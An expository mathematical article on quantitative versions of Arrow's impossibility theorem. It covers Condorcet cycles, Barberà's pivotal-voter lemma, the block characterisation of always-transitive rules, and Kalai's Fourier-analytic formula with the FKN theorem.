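# Quantitative Arrow theorems: how close to a dictatorship a nearly transitive, independent voting rule must be

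## Arrow's theorem when voters are random

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective preference. Its best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. The theorem says that when a group compares three or more alternatives pair by pair, under a few modest conditions, the only method whose results are always consistent is to copy a single member's preferences. The alternatives are usually candidates in an election, but they could also be web pages ranked by several search engines. Quantitative Arrow theorems show that if a method's results are only rarely inconsistent when voters' preferences are random, the method must be close to one whose results are always consistent.

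### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's conditions

There are n voters and k alternatives. Each voter has a strict ranking, which orders the alternatives from top to bottom with no ties. A profile is the list of all n rankings. A rule F assigns to each profile a social preference on every pair of alternatives. These preferences may form a cycle, with a above b, b above c and c above a, in which case no ranking agrees with the outcome. An outcome is transitive if, whenever a is above b and b is above c, a is also above c. Since there are no ties, this is the same as having no cycle.

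The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that majority voting can produce a cycle. *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2022) retells his example. Voter 1 has the ranking a > b > c, voter 2 has c > a > b, and voter 3 has b > c > a. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 3 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) mentions a real case, in which voters had cyclical preferences over three candidates for prime minister of Denmark.

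Majority voting has two properties that Arrow wanted, independence and unanimity. Independence, short for independence of irrelevant alternatives, means that the social ranking of a pair depends only on how each voter ranks that pair. If a voter moves c up or down without changing the order of a and b, the social ranking of a and b does not change. Methods that award points for each place in a ranking and add them up generally violate independence, because moving c can change the gap in points between a and b. Unanimity means that if every voter ranks a above b, so does F.

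Arrow's theorem states that if a rule on three or more alternatives satisfies independence and unanimity and never produces a cycle, it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always copies the ranking of one particular voter. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) uses the contrapositive, which is more useful here. If a rule satisfies independence and unanimity and is not a dictatorship, then some profile leads to a cycle. For majority voting, Condorcet's three voters form such a profile.

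In the quantitative literature, the word "dictator" also covers a rule that always reverses one voter's ranking. Mossel (2009) explains why in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, using a society of one voter whose ranking is reversed by the voting rule F. F is independent, it never produces a cycle, and either alternative of any pair can be ranked first. Without the unanimity condition, nothing excludes this rule, so the definition of "dictator" has to include it.

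### Three pair functions

Under independence, the verdict between a and b depends only on the voters' preferences between a and b, so it is a yes/no function f of those n preferences. The same is true of every other pair. An independent rule on three alternatives therefore amounts to three pair functions, where f compares a with b, g compares b with c, and h compares c with a.

Let xᵢ be + if voter i prefers a to b and − otherwise. Likewise, let yᵢ be + if voter i prefers b to c, and let zᵢ be + if voter i prefers c to a. The outcome is the triple (f(x), g(y), h(z)), where x, y and z are the strings of all n voters' signs and + means that the alternative named first wins. The last comparison runs from c to a so that the three comparisons form a cycle.

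A voter with a strict ranking can have only six of the eight conceivable sign patterns:

| Ranking | a against b | b against c | c against a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | + | + | − |
| a > c > b | + | − | − |
| b > a > c | − | + | − |
| b > c > a | − | + | + |
| c > a > b | + | − | + |
| c > b > a | − | − | + |

The missing patterns are (+, +, +) and (−, −, −). A voter with (+, +, +) would prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which is a cycle, and (−, −, −) is the same cycle in reverse. Society's preferences are read the same way from the values f(x), g(y) and h(z). If these are not all equal, they form one of the six rows above and so match a ranking. A cycle therefore occurs exactly when f(x) = g(y) = h(z).

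In Condorcet's example, the voters' patterns are (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +). Each column has two pluses and one minus, so majority rule gives society the forbidden pattern (+, +, +), which no voter has.

*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) states Arrow's theorem for three alternatives in this encoding. Suppose that f, g and h each return + on an input of all pluses and − on an input of all minuses. Suppose also that f(x), g(y) and h(z) are never all equal when x, y and z come from a legal profile, one in which no voter has three equal signs. Then there is a single voter j such that f(x) = xⱼ, g(y) = yⱼ and h(z) = zⱼ for every profile.

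### One bad profile among 6ⁿ

With three alternatives, n voters can produce 6ⁿ different profiles, or about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ for a hundred voters. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one of these profiles leads to a cycle. If an independent rule produced a cycle on just one profile out of so many, one could reasonably argue that it escapes the theorem for practical purposes.

Measuring how common cycles are requires a probability distribution over profiles. The standard choice is uniform independent voters, also called impartial culture, in which each voter independently draws one of the six rankings with equal probability. This distribution favours no alternative, and every profile has the same probability, 6⁻ⁿ, so the probability of a cycle is the share of profiles that produce one. It is not a realistic model of an electorate, and Koehler and Mossel object to the independence in particular,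 since people influence one another.

The paradox probability P(F) is the probability, in this model, that the outcome of F is not transitive. Under majority voting with three voters, a cycle occurs when the voters hold either Condorcet's three rankings or the reverses of those rankings, in any order. This happens in 12 of the 216 profiles, or one in eighteen. In 1952 Guilbaud calculated that the probability rises to about 8.8 per cent in the limit of a very large electorate.

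Other independent rules produce cycles much less often than majority voting. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) gives an example for the related problem of sorting objects into categories, and it carries over to rankings. If all the voters agree on a pair, society ranks it as they do. Otherwise, society ranks the pair according to the fixed order a > b > c. This rule satisfies independence and unanimity, and with two or more voters it is not a dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it must sometimes produce a cycle. This happens when every voter prefers c to a but the voters split on both of the other pairs. Each voter prefers c to a with probability one half, so P(F) is below 2⁻ⁿ. With twenty voters, that is less than one in a million.

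The worry about 6ⁿ is justified, because Arrow's conditions alone give no useful lower bound on the probability of a cycle. Still, hardly anyone would call this rule an escape from Arrow's theorem. It departs from a > b > c only if all the voters disagree with that order on the same pair, which has probability at most 3 × 2⁻ⁿ. On nearly every profile the votes have no effect, and the unanimity condition changes the outcome only on the rare exceptions. A rule that always returned a > b > c would avoid cycles just as well.

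### What a quantitative theorem asserts

The example shows that a rule with rare cycles need not be close to a dictatorship, because it may instead be close to a fixed ranking. So one can hope to prove only that the rule must be close to some independent rule that never cycles.

The distance D(F,G) between two rules is the probability that they give different outcomes on a random profile, even if the outcomes differ on only one pair of alternatives. With three voters and three alternatives, for instance, majority voting and the dictatorship of voter 1 give different outcomes on 114 of the 216 profiles, so the distance between them is 19/36. Rules are compared with the always-transitive class F_k(n), the set of all independent rules for k alternatives and n voters that never produce a cycle. This class contains the dictatorships and the rules that hold some or all of the ranking fixed.

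For a given number of alternatives, a quantitative Arrow theorem, of the kind that Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, proved, has this form:

> For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every number of voters n and every independent rule F with P(F) < δ, some G in the always-transitive class satisfies D(F,G) ≤ ε.

Because δ is chosen before n, the same δ must work for any number of voters. If δ could depend on n, the theorem would be trivial. With three alternatives, one could take δ = 6⁻ⁿ. Every profile has probability 6⁻ⁿ, so a rule with P(F) below that has no bad profiles and belongs to the always-transitive class. This would not address the hope that a clever rule could make cycles fade away as the electorate grows. A δ independent of n rules that out, because any family of independent rules whose paradox probability tends to zero must also get arbitrarily close to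 the always-transitive class.

Mossel also gives a version that looks more like Arrow's original. For three alternatives, suppose that F is independent, that for every ordered pair of alternatives F ranks the first above the second with probability at least ε, and that F agrees with any given dictator with probability at most 1 − ε. Then the probability of a cycle is at least some δ that depends on ε alone. The condition on pairs replaces unanimity and improves on it by excluding the nearly constant rule that unanimity allows. To derive this version, suppose that the probability of a cycle were less than δ. Then F would be so close to some always-transitive G that G too would sometimes rank each alternative above every other. The only rules in the class that do so are the dictators, and F is not close to any of them.

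The converse of the main statement is easy. If G never produces a cycle and D(F,G) ≤ ε, then F can produce a cycle only on profiles where it differs from G. These profiles have total probability at most ε, so P(F) ≤ ε. This argument does not use the independence of F. The hard part is proving that rare cycles imply a small distance.

### A test on one random profile

In computer science terms, this is a statement about property testing, which aims to distinguish large functions that have some property from those that are far from having it, without evaluating them everywhere. Mossel, who credits Kalai with noticing the connection, interprets the theorem to mean that transitivity is testable among independent rules and that the obvious test works. The test is to draw one profile at random, apply the rule, and check the outcome for a cycle.

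A rule in the always-transitive class passes on every draw. A rule at distance more than ε from the class fails each draw with probability at least δ, so after about 3/δ draws the chance that it has passed every time is at most 5 per cent. Majority voting in a large electorate produces cycles on 8.8 per cent of profiles, so 33 draws are enough. The number of draws does not grow with the number of voters, whereas checking every profile would take 6ⁿ evaluations. The test assumes that the rule is independent and does not check this.

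### From Kalai to Keller

Kalai (2002) proved the first theorem of this kind in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*. He found a formula for the probability of a transitive outcome on three alternatives, in terms of the Fourier expansions of the pair functions, and used it to prove the theorem for balanced rules, which rank each alternative of every pair first with probability exactly one half. He then asked whether this restriction could be removed. Several people, including Mossel, tried and failed to extend the Fourier argument to unbalanced rules. In 2009 Mossel proved the theorem for all independent rules and any number of alternatives, using a different and much longer argument that builds on a combinatorial proof of Arrow's theorem by the economist Salvador Barberà. His δ was extremely small, and he expected that a far better one was possible.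 A few months later Keller (2010) found one in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, and showed by example that it could not be improved much.

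## Which rules never produce a cycle

A quantitative Arrow theorem compares a rule with the class of rules that are always transitive, so it is only as informative as our knowledge of that class. The class includes dictators, but with three or more alternatives they are a small minority of it, and what we can conclude from the theorem depends on the other members.

### Rules that fix one alternative's place

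Suppose a rule on three alternatives always puts a on top and uses some function g to rank b and c. Then f is always + (a beats b) and h is always − (c loses to a). A cycle requires f, g and h to be equal, and f and h never are, so g can be any function, such as majority, one voter's preference, or the parity of the number of votes for b. The same holds if a is always at the bottom. Without unanimity, then, a rule that never cycles can be far from a dictator. With majority as g, for example, the rule agrees with any given dictator on at most a third of profiles, because a voter ranks a first (or last, if the dictator is a reversed one) in only a third of them.

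A rule with rare cycles need not be close to a dictator, even if it respects unanimity. The earlier rule that departs from a > b > c only where the voters are unanimous is an example. A small change to that rule shows that a rule with rare cycles can also be far from both dictators and rules that always give the same ranking.

For an odd number n of voters, let F be the rule that ranks a and b by majority, puts c below a unless every voter prefers c to a, and puts c below b unless every voter prefers c to b. F satisfies unanimity on all three pairs. Let G be the rule that ranks a and b by majority and always puts c last. F and G differ only if every voter prefers c to a or every voter prefers c to b. Each of these events has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and both happen together with probability 3⁻ⁿ, since each voter ranks c first with probability 1/3. So D(F,G) = 2 × 2⁻ⁿ − 3⁻ⁿ, and because G never cycles,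 P(F) is no larger than that. With 21 voters, D(F,G) is less than one in a million.

However, F is far from a dictator, because it nearly always puts c last, and a dictator does so on only a third of profiles. It is also at distance at least one half from every fixed ranking, since the majority prefers a to b exactly half the time. F is close to G, a rule in which the voters have power over one pair and almost none over the other two. As Filmus points out, Mossel dealt with this difficulty by working out every rule that never cycles.

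### Pivotal voters and Barberà's lemma

Mossel's list is based on an idea from Barberà's *Pivotal voters* (1980). A voter is pivotal for a pair function if changing that voter's sign changes the result for at least one choice of the other votes. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, every voter is pivotal for every pair, because the others can split evenly.

A constant function has no pivotal voter, and every other function has at least one. A nonconstant function is + on some input and − on another, and we can turn the first input into the second by changing one vote at a time. The value has to flip at some step, and the voter whose vote changed at that step is pivotal. If voter i is the only pivotal voter, the other votes never matter, so the function either copies voter i's sign or reverses it.

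Barberà's lemma concerns two voters who are pivotal for different pairs:

> Let F be an independent rule on three alternatives. If voter i is pivotal for f and a different voter j is pivotal for g, then F produces a cycle on some profile.

Relabelling the alternatives gives the same statement for g and h, or for h and f. The proof below follows Mossel, who uses signs where Barberà used preference relations.

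Number the two voters 1 and 2. Since voter 1 is pivotal for f, there are signs x₂, …, xₙ for the others such that f(x) changes with x₁. Since voter 2 is pivotal for g, there are signs y₁, y₃, …, yₙ such that g(y) changes with y₂. Fix all of these, and leave x₁ and y₂ open for now. For the third comparison, set z₁ = −y₁ and zᵢ = −xᵢ for every other voter. The votes then look like this:

| Voter | a against b | b against c | c against a |
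|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | y₁ | −y₁ |
| 2 | x₂ | open | −x₂ |
| each i ≥ 3 | xᵢ | yᵢ | −xᵢ |

Every row contains two opposite signs, whatever goes into the open cells. No row can be (+, +, +) or (−, −, −), so each voter has a legitimate ranking. The column for c against a has no open cell, which means that h(z) already has a definite value. Now choose x₁ so that f(x) equals that value, and choose y₂ so that g(y) does too. All three pair functions agree, and the outcome is a cycle. ∎

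The unanimous rule F above, with three voters, is a good test of the lemma. Voter 1 is pivotal for the majority between a and b if x₂ = + and x₃ = −. Voter 2 is pivotal for b against c if y₁ = y₃ = −, because society ranks c above b only when all three voters do. The recipe gives z = (+, −, +), and h(z) = − because the voters do not all prefer c to a. Setting x₁ = − and y₂ = − completes the profile, in which voters 1 and 3 have c > b > a and voter 2 has a > c > b. Society then ranks b above a by majority, a above c by default, and c above b by unanimity. Only 6 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle, and the recipe gives one of them without a search.

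The proof works for any h, even a constant one. Because it uses the rankings of only two voters, with everyone else's fixed, Mossel could later estimate how often such cycles occur as well as prove that they exist.

When a rule uses the same function f for all three comparisons, the lemma gives Arrow's theorem almost at once, as Mossel (2020) shows in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*. If f is constant, every outcome is a cycle. If f has at least two pivotal voters, the lemma gives a cycle, because one of them is pivotal for the first pair and another for the second. So a rule of this kind that never produces a cycle has exactly one pivotal voter, who is a dictator.

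### The case of three alternatives

Exactly two kinds of independent rule never produce a cycle when the three pair functions may differ. In the first kind, two of the functions are constants of opposite sign, so one alternative is always at the top or always at the bottom. The second kind is a dictatorship.

Suppose first that at least two of the functions are constant, say f and g. If their signs are opposite, b is always at the top or always at the bottom, and there is nothing more to prove. If both are +, then h can never be +, since any z with h(z) = + belongs to some profile, and that profile would give the cycle (+, +, +). So h is always −, which is opposite to f, and the rule always returns a > b > c. If both are −, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

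Now suppose that at least two functions are not constant, say f and g. Each has a pivotal voter, and by Barberà's lemma no pivotal voter of f can differ from a pivotal voter of g. So f and g have the same single pivotal voter i. If h is not constant, the same argument shows that its only pivotal voter is i.

The function h cannot be constant. Voter i can hold any combination of preferences on the first two pairs, because the sign for c against a can always be chosen to complete a ranking. If h were constant, voter i could therefore make f and g both equal to that constant, which would give a cycle. So each of the three functions either copies voter i's sign or reverses it.

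It remains to show that they all do the same thing. Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the three choices, with + for copying and − for reversing. If these are not all equal, then (s₁, s₂, s₃) is itself the sign pattern of a ranking. Give voter i that ranking. Every function that copies receives a + and every function that reverses receives a −, so the outcome is (+, +, +), a cycle. Hence voter i's ranking is either copied on all three pairs or reversed on all three. ∎

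Three voters can cast 2³ = 8 combinations of votes on a pair, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible pair functions, of which 254 are not constant. There are therefore 6 × 254 = 1,524 rules that fix one alternative at the top or bottom and let the votes decide the remaining pair. Adding the six fixed rankings and the six dictators (three voters, each copied or reversed) makes 1,536 always-transitive rules, out of 256³, or about 16.8 million, independent ones. With n voters, there are only 2n dictators, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible functions for the remaining pair.

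### Blocks of alternatives

For any number of alternatives, Mossel proved that an independent rule belongs to the always-transitive class exactly when the alternatives split into blocks A₁, …, Aᵣ with the following properties:

- The rule always ranks everything in an earlier block above everything in a later one.
- Each block of three or more alternatives has a dictator, who may be a different voter in different blocks.
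- In each block of two, an arbitrary non-constant function of the voters' preferences on that pair decides the order.

A block can also contain a single alternative, which needs no ordering. With six candidates, for example, the rule could copy voter 1's ranking of the first three, place the next two below them in the order the majority prefers, and always rank the sixth last. Mossel gives an example with no dictator, in which a and b always rank above c and d, and the order within each pair can be any function of how the voters rank that pair.

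Rules of this form never cycle. A cycle through more than one block would have to return from a later block to an earlier one, which is impossible, and each block contains either a single voter's ranking or a single comparison, neither of which can cycle. The converse, that every rule that never cycles has this form, is harder and is proved by induction on the number of alternatives. If we remove one alternative, w, the rule is still well defined on the others because of independence, and they form blocks by the induction hypothesis. It remains to find where w goes.

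If w is always above or always below each block as a whole, then by transitivity it has a fixed place in the order of the blocks and forms a block of its own. Otherwise w mixes with some block, meaning that some profile puts w above a member of the block and some profile puts w below a member. In that case w must always rank above every later block. To see why, suppose some profile ranks v, from a later block, above w, and let u be a member of the mixed block that w sometimes beats. Since u is always above v, this profile gives u > v > w, and a profile in which w beats u gives w > u > v. None of the three is always at the top or always at the bottom, so by the three-alternative case this triple has a dictator. But a dictator would sometimes put v above u, contradicting the fact that u is always above v. By the same reasoning, w always ranks below every earlier block, so w joins the block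 it mixes with.

If that block had one member, adding w makes it a pair whose order can go either way. If it had two, none of the three alternatives is now always ranked top or always ranked bottom, so the block has a dictator by the three-alternative case. If the block already had a dictator, we can choose two of its members such that w sometimes beats one and sometimes loses to the other. These two and w form a triple with a dictator, who must be the same voter because that voter already decides between the two old members. Further triples show that this voter decides every comparison with w.

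Arrow's theorem is a special case. If no pair has a fixed order, there is only one block, and with three or more alternatives that block has a dictator, whose ranking the rule either copies or reverses. Unanimity rules out reversal.

### Wilson's theorem and ties

The economist Robert Wilson found most of this structure in 1972, in a setting where both the voters and society may rank alternatives as equal. He replaced unanimity with the weaker requirement that no pair have a fixed strict order. He found that an independent and transitive rule must then have a dictator or an "inverse-dictator", unless it declares everything tied. The term "inverse-dictator" comes from Tanaka (2003), *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*. Without even this weaker requirement, Wilson showed that the alternatives divide into blocks in a fixed order,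 where each block of more than two alternatives is either always tied or ranked by a dictator.

Mossel's two accounts of how his theorem relates to Wilson's do not quite match. In 2009 he wrote that Wilson's result does not imply his, since an impossibility theorem for a larger set of preferences need not carry over to a smaller one. In the 2020 survey he wrote that the block theorem "follows easily" from Wilson. The later view seems right. A rule for strict rankings can be extended to rankings with ties by breaking every voter's ties according to one fixed order of the alternatives. The extended rule is still independent and transitive, so Wilson's theorem applies to it, and restricting it to strict rankings gives the blocks. Mossel's proof is still more useful here because it uses Barberà's lemma, which has a quantitative form.

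Wilson's description is incomplete for pairs about which the dictator is indifferent. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, show by example that ranking these pairs arbitrarily can produce a cycle. In their example, voter 1 is the dictator. When voter 1 is indifferent about a pair and voter 2 is not, the rule ranks a above b, b above c, or c above a, depending on the pair. This rule is independent and unanimous, but it cycles whenever voter 1 is indifferent among all three alternatives and voter 2 has a strict ranking.

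Their full characterization is recursive. Within a block of three or more options that is not always tied, the pairs that the dictator leaves undecided pass to another rule with the same structure, which may have its own blocks and dictators. They compare this to a chain of command in which a chief executive ranks four options. If she is indifferent between the first two, a subordinate decides, and if she is indifferent between the last two, the other employees take a majority vote.

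## The Fourier formula for cycles and Kalai's theorem for balanced rules

Each of a balanced rule's three pair functions returns + on exactly half of its inputs, so none is constant. This means that no alternative is always ranked first or last, and the only balanced rules that never cycle are the dictators. Kalai's theorem bounds a balanced rule's distance to the nearest dictator by a constant times P(F). The proof starts from an exact formula for the probability of a cycle.

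### Yes/no functions as polynomials

If + stands for the number 1 and − for −1, we can write any yes/no function of the votes as a polynomial. For majority rule with three voters, the polynomial is

> Maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For example, with the votes (+, +, −), the first three terms sum to ½ and the last term is also ½, so the result is 1.

O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a recipe that works for any function f of n signs. The product (1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × (1 − x₃)/2 equals 1 on the input (+, +, −) and 0 on every other input. Build such a product for each input, multiply it by the value of f there, and add up the results. Because xᵢ² = 1, no variable needs a power higher than one, so each term is a number times the product of the signs of some set S of voters. Write χ_S(x) for this product, which counts as 1 when S is empty, and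 f̂(S) for the number in front of it. The result is the Fourier expansion of f:

> f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets of voters. The numbers f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f.

Under uniform independent voters, the n signs on any one pair are independent, and each is + with probability one half. Write E for the average over random votes. If S and T are different sets, χ_S(x)χ_T(x) averages to zero. Voters in both sets drop out because xᵢ² = 1, and every voter in only one of the sets contributes a factor whose average is zero. If S = T, the product is always 1. So when we multiply the expansions of two functions and take the average, only the matching terms survive:

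> E[f(x)g(x)] = Σ_S f̂(S)ĝ(S).

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, call this Plancherel's theorem. When g = f, the left side is the average of f(x)², which is 1. The squares of the Fourier coefficients therefore sum to 1, which is Parseval's identity.

The square f̂(S)² is the weight of f on S. The level of S is the number of voters in it, and Wₖ is the total weight of f at level k. Majority of three has weight ¼ on each single voter and ¼ on the set of all three, so W₁ = ¾ and W₃ = ¼.

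The coefficient of the empty set is the average of f, so f is balanced exactly when W₀ = 0. The coefficient of a single voter i is E[f(x)xᵢ], which equals 1 − 2Pr[f(x) ≠ xᵢ]. If this coefficient is close to 1, f(x) almost always equals xᵢ, and if it is close to −1, f(x) almost always equals −xᵢ.

If all of the weight is on level one, f copies or reverses a single voter. In that case f(x) = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, and flipping voter i's vote changes f by ±2cᵢ. Since f is 1 or −1, it can only change by 0 or ±2, so each cᵢ is 0, 1 or −1. The squares of the cᵢ sum to 1, so exactly one cᵢ is not zero.

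### Kalai's formula

A cycle occurs when f(x), g(y) and h(z) are all equal. Kindler and Novikov (2008), in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Functions, and applications in CS*, detect this by squaring a sum. If u, v and w are three signs, u + v + w is 3 or −3 when they are all equal and 1 or −1 when they are not. Its square, 3 + 2(uv + vw + wu), is therefore 9 or 1. It follows that

> (1 + uv + vw + wu)/4

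is 1 when the three signs are equal and 0 otherwise. Putting in the three social verdicts and taking averages gives

> P(F) = ¼ ...

Although a cycle involves all three comparisons, its probability depends only on how the verdicts agree two at a time.

Next we compute the correlation between one voter's preferences on two pairs. Of the six rankings, only a > b > c and c > b > a give the same sign to a against b and b against c. The other four give opposite signs. So E[xᵢyᵢ] = 2/6 − 4/6 = −1/3, and the same holds for the other two combinations of pairs. The correlation is negative because a voter's three signs can never all be equal.

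We can produce the same kind of random inputs by drawing x at random and reversing each of its signs independently with probability 2/3 to get y. Computer scientists call this noise, and O'Donnell illustrates it with a voting machine that misrecords each vote with a small fixed probability. The average E[f(x)g(y)] is the noise correlation of f and g.

To calculate it, expand both functions and look at the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(y). Different voters are independent, so this is a product with one factor for each voter. A voter who belongs to only one of the two sets contributes E[xᵢ] or E[yᵢ], which is zero. A voter in both sets contributes −1/3, and a voter in neither contributes 1. So again only the terms with S = T survive, each with a factor of −1/3 for every voter in S. Writing |S| for the number of voters in S, we have

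> E[f(x)g(y)] = Σ_S (−1/3)^|S| f̂(S)ĝ(S).

Applying this to all three combinations gives Kalai's formula:

> P(F) = ¼ + ¼ Σ_S (−1/3)^|S| [f̂(S)ĝ(S) + ĝ(S)ĥ(S) + ĥ(S)f̂(S)].

The formula holds for every independent rule on three alternatives, balanced or not.

### Dictators and majorities in the formula

When one function f decides all three pairs, the three products in the bracket are all f̂(S)², and the formula becomes

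> P(F) = ¼ + ¾W₀ − ¼W₁ + (1/12)W₂ − (1/36)W₃ + …

where each coefficient after the ¼ is −1/3 times the previous one. For a dictator, W₁ = 1 and P(F) = ¼ − ¼ = 0. For a constant function, W₀ = 1 and P(F) = 1, since all three verdicts are always the same. The parity of two votes, f(x) = x₁x₂, has all its weight on level two, so it produces a cycle with probability 1/3.

For majority of three, P(F) = ¼ − 3/16 − 1/144 = 1/18, which agrees with the direct count of 12 profiles out of 216.

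In a large electorate, we can calculate the noise correlation of majority without knowing its Fourier coefficients. By the central limit theorem, the vote margins on two pairs, each divided by √n, behave like two Gaussian variables with correlation −1/3. A formula that Sheppard proved in 1899 gives the probability that two such variables have opposite signs as arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 0.608. The noise correlation is then 1 − 2 × 0.608, or about −0.216, and the paradox probability tends to

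> ¼ + ¾ × (−0.216) ≈ 0.088.

This is the 8.8 per cent that Guilbaud stated in 1952. O'Donnell credits the first proof to Garman and Kamien. He calls the complementary probability, that of a transitive outcome, Guilbaud's number; it is 3 arccos(−1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.912.

### Rare cycles and level-one weight

Suppose that one balanced function decides all three pairs. Since W₀ = 0, the only terms in the formula that reduce the probability of a cycle come from odd levels. Level one has the coefficient −¼, and no other level has a coefficient below −1/36. With W for the level-one weight, this gives

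> P(F) ≥ ¼ − ¼W − (1/36)(1 − W) = (2/9)(1 − W),

which means that 1 − W is at most (9/2)P(F). Majority of three attains equality, because all its weight off level one is on level three.

If P(F) = 0, the bound gives W = 1, so f is a dictator. This proves Arrow's theorem for rules of this kind. TCSLib's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* formalizes Kalai's argument in Lean, a language where a computer checks every step of a proof. The formal version covers a single function that respects unanimity and is odd, meaning that reversing every vote reverses the result. It proves only the exact theorem and does not cover rules that rarely cycle.

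When the three pair functions differ, f̂(S) and ĝ(S) can have opposite signs, so even levels can also reduce the probability of a cycle. Keller (2018) explains in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions* that Kalai's proof bounds sums of products such as f̂(S)ĝ(S) with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that |Σpᵢqᵢ| ≤ √(Σpᵢ²) × √(Σqᵢ²).

Let α, β and γ be the weights of f, g and h off level one. The level-one terms of E[f(x)g(y)] have the factor −1/3, and by Cauchy–Schwarz their sum is no lower than −⅓√((1 − α)(1 − β)). All the remaining terms have factors of size at most 1/9, so their sum is no lower than −(1/9)√(αβ). A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so

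> E[f(x)g(y)] ≥ −⅓(1 − (α + β)/2) − (1/9)(α + β)/2 = −⅓ + (α + β)/9.

Adding the corresponding bounds for the other two combinations gives −1 + 2(α + β + γ)/9. Kalai's formula then gives P(F) ≥ (α + β + γ)/18, or

> α + β + γ ≤ 18 P(F).

So if cycles are rare, all three functions have nearly all of their weight on level one, with a bound that does not depend on the number of voters.

### The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem

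A function with all its weight on level one is a dictator, but so far we know only that nearly all of the weight is there. One might imagine a function that spreads this weight thinly over thousands of voters. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor (2002), in *Boolean functions whose Fourier transform is concentrated on the first two levels*, ruled this out, and they mention social choice as an application. For balanced functions, the theorem is:

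> There is a constant C such that, if a balanced function f has weight at least 1 − δ on level one, then for some voter i, f differs from xᵢ or from −xᵢ on at most a fraction Cδ of inputs.

The general theorem assumes that the weight is on levels zero and one together, and also allows f to be close to a constant.

This is because f takes only the values 1 and −1. A weighted sum of many votes, each with a small weight, has a bell-shaped distribution with many values near zero, so no two-valued function can match it closely. Majority comes closest when all voters have equal weight, and its level-one weight in a large electorate is only 2/π, or about 0.64.

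*FKN, first proof, rewritten* (Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, 2021) turns this idea into a half-page proof. Its functions take the values 0 and 1, but the argument is slightly simpler with the values 1 and −1. Let ℓ(x) = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ be the level-one part of f, with total weight 1 − δ. By Plancherel's theorem, E[f(x)ℓ(x)] is the sum of the squares cᵢ², which is 1 − δ. Since f(x) is 1 or −1, f(x)ℓ(x) is at most |ℓ(x)|, so the average of |ℓ(x)| is at least 1 − δ.

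For a Gaussian variable with variance 1, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.798. An inequality by König, Schütt and Tomczak-Jaegermann limits how far a weighted sum of signs can depart from this. If M is the largest of the |cᵢ|, and the squares sum to at most 1, it gives

> E|ℓ(x)| ≤ 0.798 + 0.202 M,

up to rounding. Combined with the lower bound of 1 − δ, this shows that M is at least 1 − δ/0.202, which is more than 1 − 5δ. Some voter i therefore has a coefficient of size at least 1 − 5δ. Because that coefficient is 1 − 2Pr[f(x) ≠ xᵢ], f differs from xᵢ or −xᵢ on at most a fraction 2.5δ of inputs. ∎

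Jendrej, Oleszkiewicz and Wojtaszczyk (2015) report in *On some extensions of the FKN theorem* that the original paper's second, more elementary proof had a gap, which Kindler and Safra later repaired. Jendrej and colleagues also found nearly the best possible bound. For small δ, the distance from f to a dictator is at most δ/4 plus an error of order δ² log(1/δ). The main term cannot be smaller, because if f differs from xᵢ on a fraction η of inputs, its coefficient on voter i is 1 − 2η, so its level-one weight is at least (1 − 2η)² and η is at least δ/4.

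### One voter and one sign

The theorem gives a voter and a sign for each pair function, but the voter and sign may differ among the three functions. Let G be the rule whose pair functions copy or reverse these voters, according to the signs. Kalai's formula gives G's paradox probability from the noise correlations between its pair functions. Two functions have a noise correlation of −1/3 if both copy or both reverse the same voter, 1/3 if one copies that voter and the other reverses, and 0 if they depend on different voters.

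| Voters behind the three comparisons | Copying or reversing | P(G) |
|---|---|---|
| the same for all three | the same on all three | 0 |
| the same for all three | not the same on all three | 1/3 |
| the same for exactly two | the same on those two | 1/6 |
| the same for exactly two | opposite on those two | 1/3 |
| three different voters | any | 1/4 |

Unless G is a dictator, then, it produces cycles with probability at least 1/6, which is too often for a rule close to F. By the bound above, each pair function of F differs from the corresponding function of G on at most 2.5 times its weight off level one. These weights sum to at most 18P(F), so D(F,G) is at most 45P(F). A cycle under G is either a cycle under F or occurs on a profile where the two rules differ, so P(G) is at most 46P(F). If P(F) is below 1/276, P(G) is below 1/6, and G must be a dictator. If P(F) is 1/276 or more, 276P(F)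 is at least 1 and bounds any distance trivially. This proves Kalai's theorem:

> There is a constant K such that every balanced independent rule F on three alternatives is within distance K × P(F) of a dictator.

In the paper on the tight bound, Keller describes Kalai's result as a theorem about neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike and so use a single odd function, but the proof works for every balanced rule. The constant 276 is much larger than necessary when cycles are rare. If we replace 2.5δ with the bound of Jendrej and colleagues, D(F,G) is at most about 4.5P(F) for small P(F). If one function decides all three pairs, we can also use the better estimate 1 − W ≤ (9/2)P(F), which lowers the factor to 27/8, or about 3.4.

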